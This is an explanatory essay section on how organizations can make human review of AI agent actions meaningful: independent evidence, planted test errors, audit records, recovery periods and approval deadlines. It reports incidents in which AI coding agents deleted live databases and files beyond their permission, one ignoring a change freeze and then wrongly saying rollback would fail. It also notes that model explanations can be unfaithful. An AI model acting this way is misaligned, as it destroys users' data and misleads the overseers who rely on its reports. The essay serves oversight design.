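Reviewers also need a source of information other than the system they are checking. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, although Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes. It then told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work.

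The agent's answer was wrong, and Lemkin recovered the data manually. The Stack pointed out that Replit's own quick-start guide described a rollback feature that covered database changes. Lemkin said afterward that he should have challenged the agent's answer. The guide was evidence independent of the agent, and checking it would have taken a few minutes.

Some common aids for reviewers may come from the same system that proposed the action. IMDA suggests showing a confidence score with each request, and CodeBuddy explains complicated commands in plain language. Both help reviewers who would otherwise not understand the request. But if the model that proposed a command also writes the explanation, the same misunderstanding can make both wrong. In PocketOS's case, the agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. An honest explanation based on that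 guess would have reassured a reviewer.

Better evidence comes from a separate source. For a deletion, the cloud provider's records can show which live services use the storage volume. For a payment, the reviewer can compare the account number with one the supplier confirmed by telephone. An organization can automate many of these comparisons, which leaves the reviewer more time for cases where the sources disagree.

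### Measuring whether approval is real

IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposals and how long each review takes. Very few rejections may mean reviewers approve everything, and very short reviews may mean they are tired or trust the system too much. Both measures are easy to collect because the software can record them automatically.

The refusal rate is hard to interpret on its own. Suppose 2% of requests are wrong, and a careful reviewer catches 60% of those but also refuses 5% of the sound ones. This reviewer refuses about 6% of all requests (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.061). Someone who refused 6% of requests at random would catch only about 6% of the errors.

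A high refusal rate is also ambiguous. Leroy Mrozowski, who leads software modernization at a Navy weapons center, said that teams there reject about 70% of AI-generated code before it reaches production, according to GovCIO Media's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer*. Those developers are clearly willing to refuse, but the rate may be high partly because the tool writes poor code, and it does not show how many errors remain in the 30% they accept.

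Review time has a similar limit as a measure. If a proper check takes six minutes and the typical review takes 40 seconds, the reviews are almost certainly inadequate. But a reviewer can leave a request open for six minutes while doing something else. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from those of their colleagues. In a team where nearly everyone approves requests without checking them, this method would flag the one reviewer who does check.

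Planting errors is a more direct test. The organization adds requests it knows to be wrong to the queue and counts how many the reviewer catches, to estimate the "share of errors caught" term in the review inequality. Airport security agencies similarly use software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. The organization should also plant requests it knows to be sound, because otherwise a reviewer who refused everything would get a perfect score.

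The test needs enough cases to be informative. A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 planted errors has a measured rate of 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 81%. With 120 out of 200, the range narrows to about 53% to 67%. Planting 200 errors over 20 working days means ten a day, which would take an hour to review at six minutes each. That is a small part of the day's work for a team of ten but a sixth of it for a single reviewer.

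Errors planted to test a reviewer must resemble real ones, and the software must block any that the reviewer approves. Armed forces would have to run this test in exercises, since nobody should put a false target into a live strike list.

### Records and reviews of failures

Good records show what the system did, what the reviewer saw, how long the review took and who made the decision. The Department of War requires software teams to use only AI tools that designated officials can audit, and to record which AI models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test code. These records help investigators trace a fault to a tool. They would be more useful for accountability if they also showed what the developer checked before approving the code.

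The record of commands sent to Railway is much better evidence of the agent's behavior than the agent's own explanation. Crane published what he called the agent's written confession, in which it listed the rules it had broken. But a model can produce a convincing explanation after the fact whether or not it matches what caused the action. IMDA warns that even the reasoning a model writes out as it works may not faithfully explain what it does.

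Organizations also need to review small failures before they become large ones. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer lost a storage volume. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on the company's support forum, an employee replied that deletions through this route were immediate and permanent, while deletions through the website had a 48-hour recovery period. Railway gave both routes the recovery period only after the PocketOS case became public. If someone had been responsible for asking why one route was safer than the other, the first loss might have prompted the change.

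Baum and colleagues sort failures by type to decide whom to question. In a failure of specification, the person in charge set the wrong limits. In a failure of translation, the limits were right but staff turned them into poor instructions. In a failure of compliance, the agent broke good instructions, and in a failure of inspection, nobody examined the results properly. At PocketOS, leaving a powerful token within the agent's reach looks like a failure of specification, so questions about it should go to whoever managed the company's tokens as well as the agent's makers.

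A review that blames only "human error" does not identify who was responsible. After an AI agent reportedly deleted a finished television season in October 2026, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 investigated and blamed "the human factor" instead of AI, according to Tom's Hardware. The backup system had also failed, so the producers had to edit the season again from the raw footage. TV4 has kept the details private, so the public cannot tell whether the fault lay with whoever gave the software access, whoever ran the backups, or someone else.

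An organization can impose consequences for a failure without punishing anyone. It can take a permission away from an agent, move a reviewer to other work or require a manager to explain the failure to the board. If every admission leads to punishment, people will hide the near misses that others could learn from. To avoid this, American aviation regulators generally waive penalties for pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. A similar rule for AI systems could protect a reviewer who reports approving something by mistake and still let the organization act against one who conceals it.

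### Making actions reversible

Making an action reversible is often easier than reviewing it well. All deletions on Railway now have a 48-hour recovery period, and Abdelwahab says the company also delays deleting backups. Fortune reported that, after the Replit incident, Replit's chief executive said the company had begun to separate test databases from live ones automatically and was developing a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

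The law professor William Baude asked a Claude agent to correct page numbers in old lecture notes and returned from lunch to find that it had deleted a year of notes and the current syllabus. No one had approved the deletion, and the agent did not need approval to carry it out. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, Baude recovered the files from a separate copy in Dropbox, an online storage service.

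Recovery periods have to be long enough for people to notice a problem. If an agent deletes a database at 5 p.m. on Friday, a 48-hour period ends at 5 p.m. on Sunday, before most staff return. A company that closes on weekends needs at least three days. The token that the agent used for the deletion must also not let it shorten the period or erase the backup.

An email system can hold outgoing messages for ten minutes, and a bank can hold an unusual payment until the next day. These delays give the owner a chance to step in without having to decide on every item. They cannot help once a secret is out or a person is dead, so reviewers should spend most of their time on actions that could have those results.

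### When nobody can act in time

Some decisions happen too quickly for anyone to review, so the owner has to make them in advance. Baum and colleagues draw on the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who divided the supervision of automated systems into planning, teaching the system, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the results. People are worst at monitoring, because their attention drifts when a system usually works. Planning and teaching happen before the system acts, and learning happens afterward, so a supervisor can still do all three well when the action takes only a second.

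An advance decision has to include what the system should do if nobody answers. IMDA recommends refusing by default when a supervisor is unreachable or when the agent tries something no policy covers. That is sensible for most payments, which can go out an hour later, but it would be disastrous for a ship's missile defense. The owner should choose the default for each class of action by comparing the loss from taking a wrong action with the loss from failing to take a right one.

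The default can also be a third option that is easier to undo than the other two. For example, software that detects a possibly stolen credit card can freeze it until the customer calls. This inconveniences the customer if the card was not stolen, but prevents most of the loss if it was. Such an option seldom exists for weapons, which is why limits on place, time and type of target matter so much.

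An advance decision can also go out of date, as the Minab record did. It should have an expiry date and a list of events that cancel it, such as the arrival of civilian aircraft near the ship. Renewing it requires the owner to look at the facts again and makes clear who was accountable on any given day.

### Making officials answer for delay

All of these steps take time and money, and the threat of blame can make owners too cautious. On September 28, 2026, Hegseth signed a memorandum that tries to correct this for counter-drone equipment, which US bases need because small drones increasingly fly over them. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that officials who review requests must now treat delay as an operational risk.

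The memorandum makes officials accountable for obstruction, much as other rules make them accountable for harm. According to ExecutiveGov, every approval hurdle gets a responsible owner, a deadline and a way to escalate disputes. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the counter-drone task force. If an official has not answered within 30 days, the requester must notify the defense secretary's front office.

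It also bars a military service from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. Lawyers should finish reviewing a weapon within ten days of getting the information they need. When tests point to low or manageable risk, officials are to issue temporary or conditional approvals while others complete the paperwork. These changes affect how quickly troops get the equipment but not the rules on when they may use it.

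A base without a working defense is in danger, and an official who leaves a request unanswered for months has in effect refused it without giving a reason. Temporary approval is a good way to handle uncertainty because the official can withdraw it, as long as the equipment does nothing irreversible in the meantime. That is often true of a jammer, but less so of a system that fires at aircraft.

The memorandum risks replacing one imbalance with another. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, officials must sign an explanation when they refuse but not when they approve, which gives an official who is short of time a reason to approve. The ten-day limit could have the same effect if reviews increase and the number of lawyers does not. Hegseth could keep the deadlines and correct most of this by requiring signed reasons for approvals too, and by publishing how often approved systems later fail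 alongside how long the approvals took.
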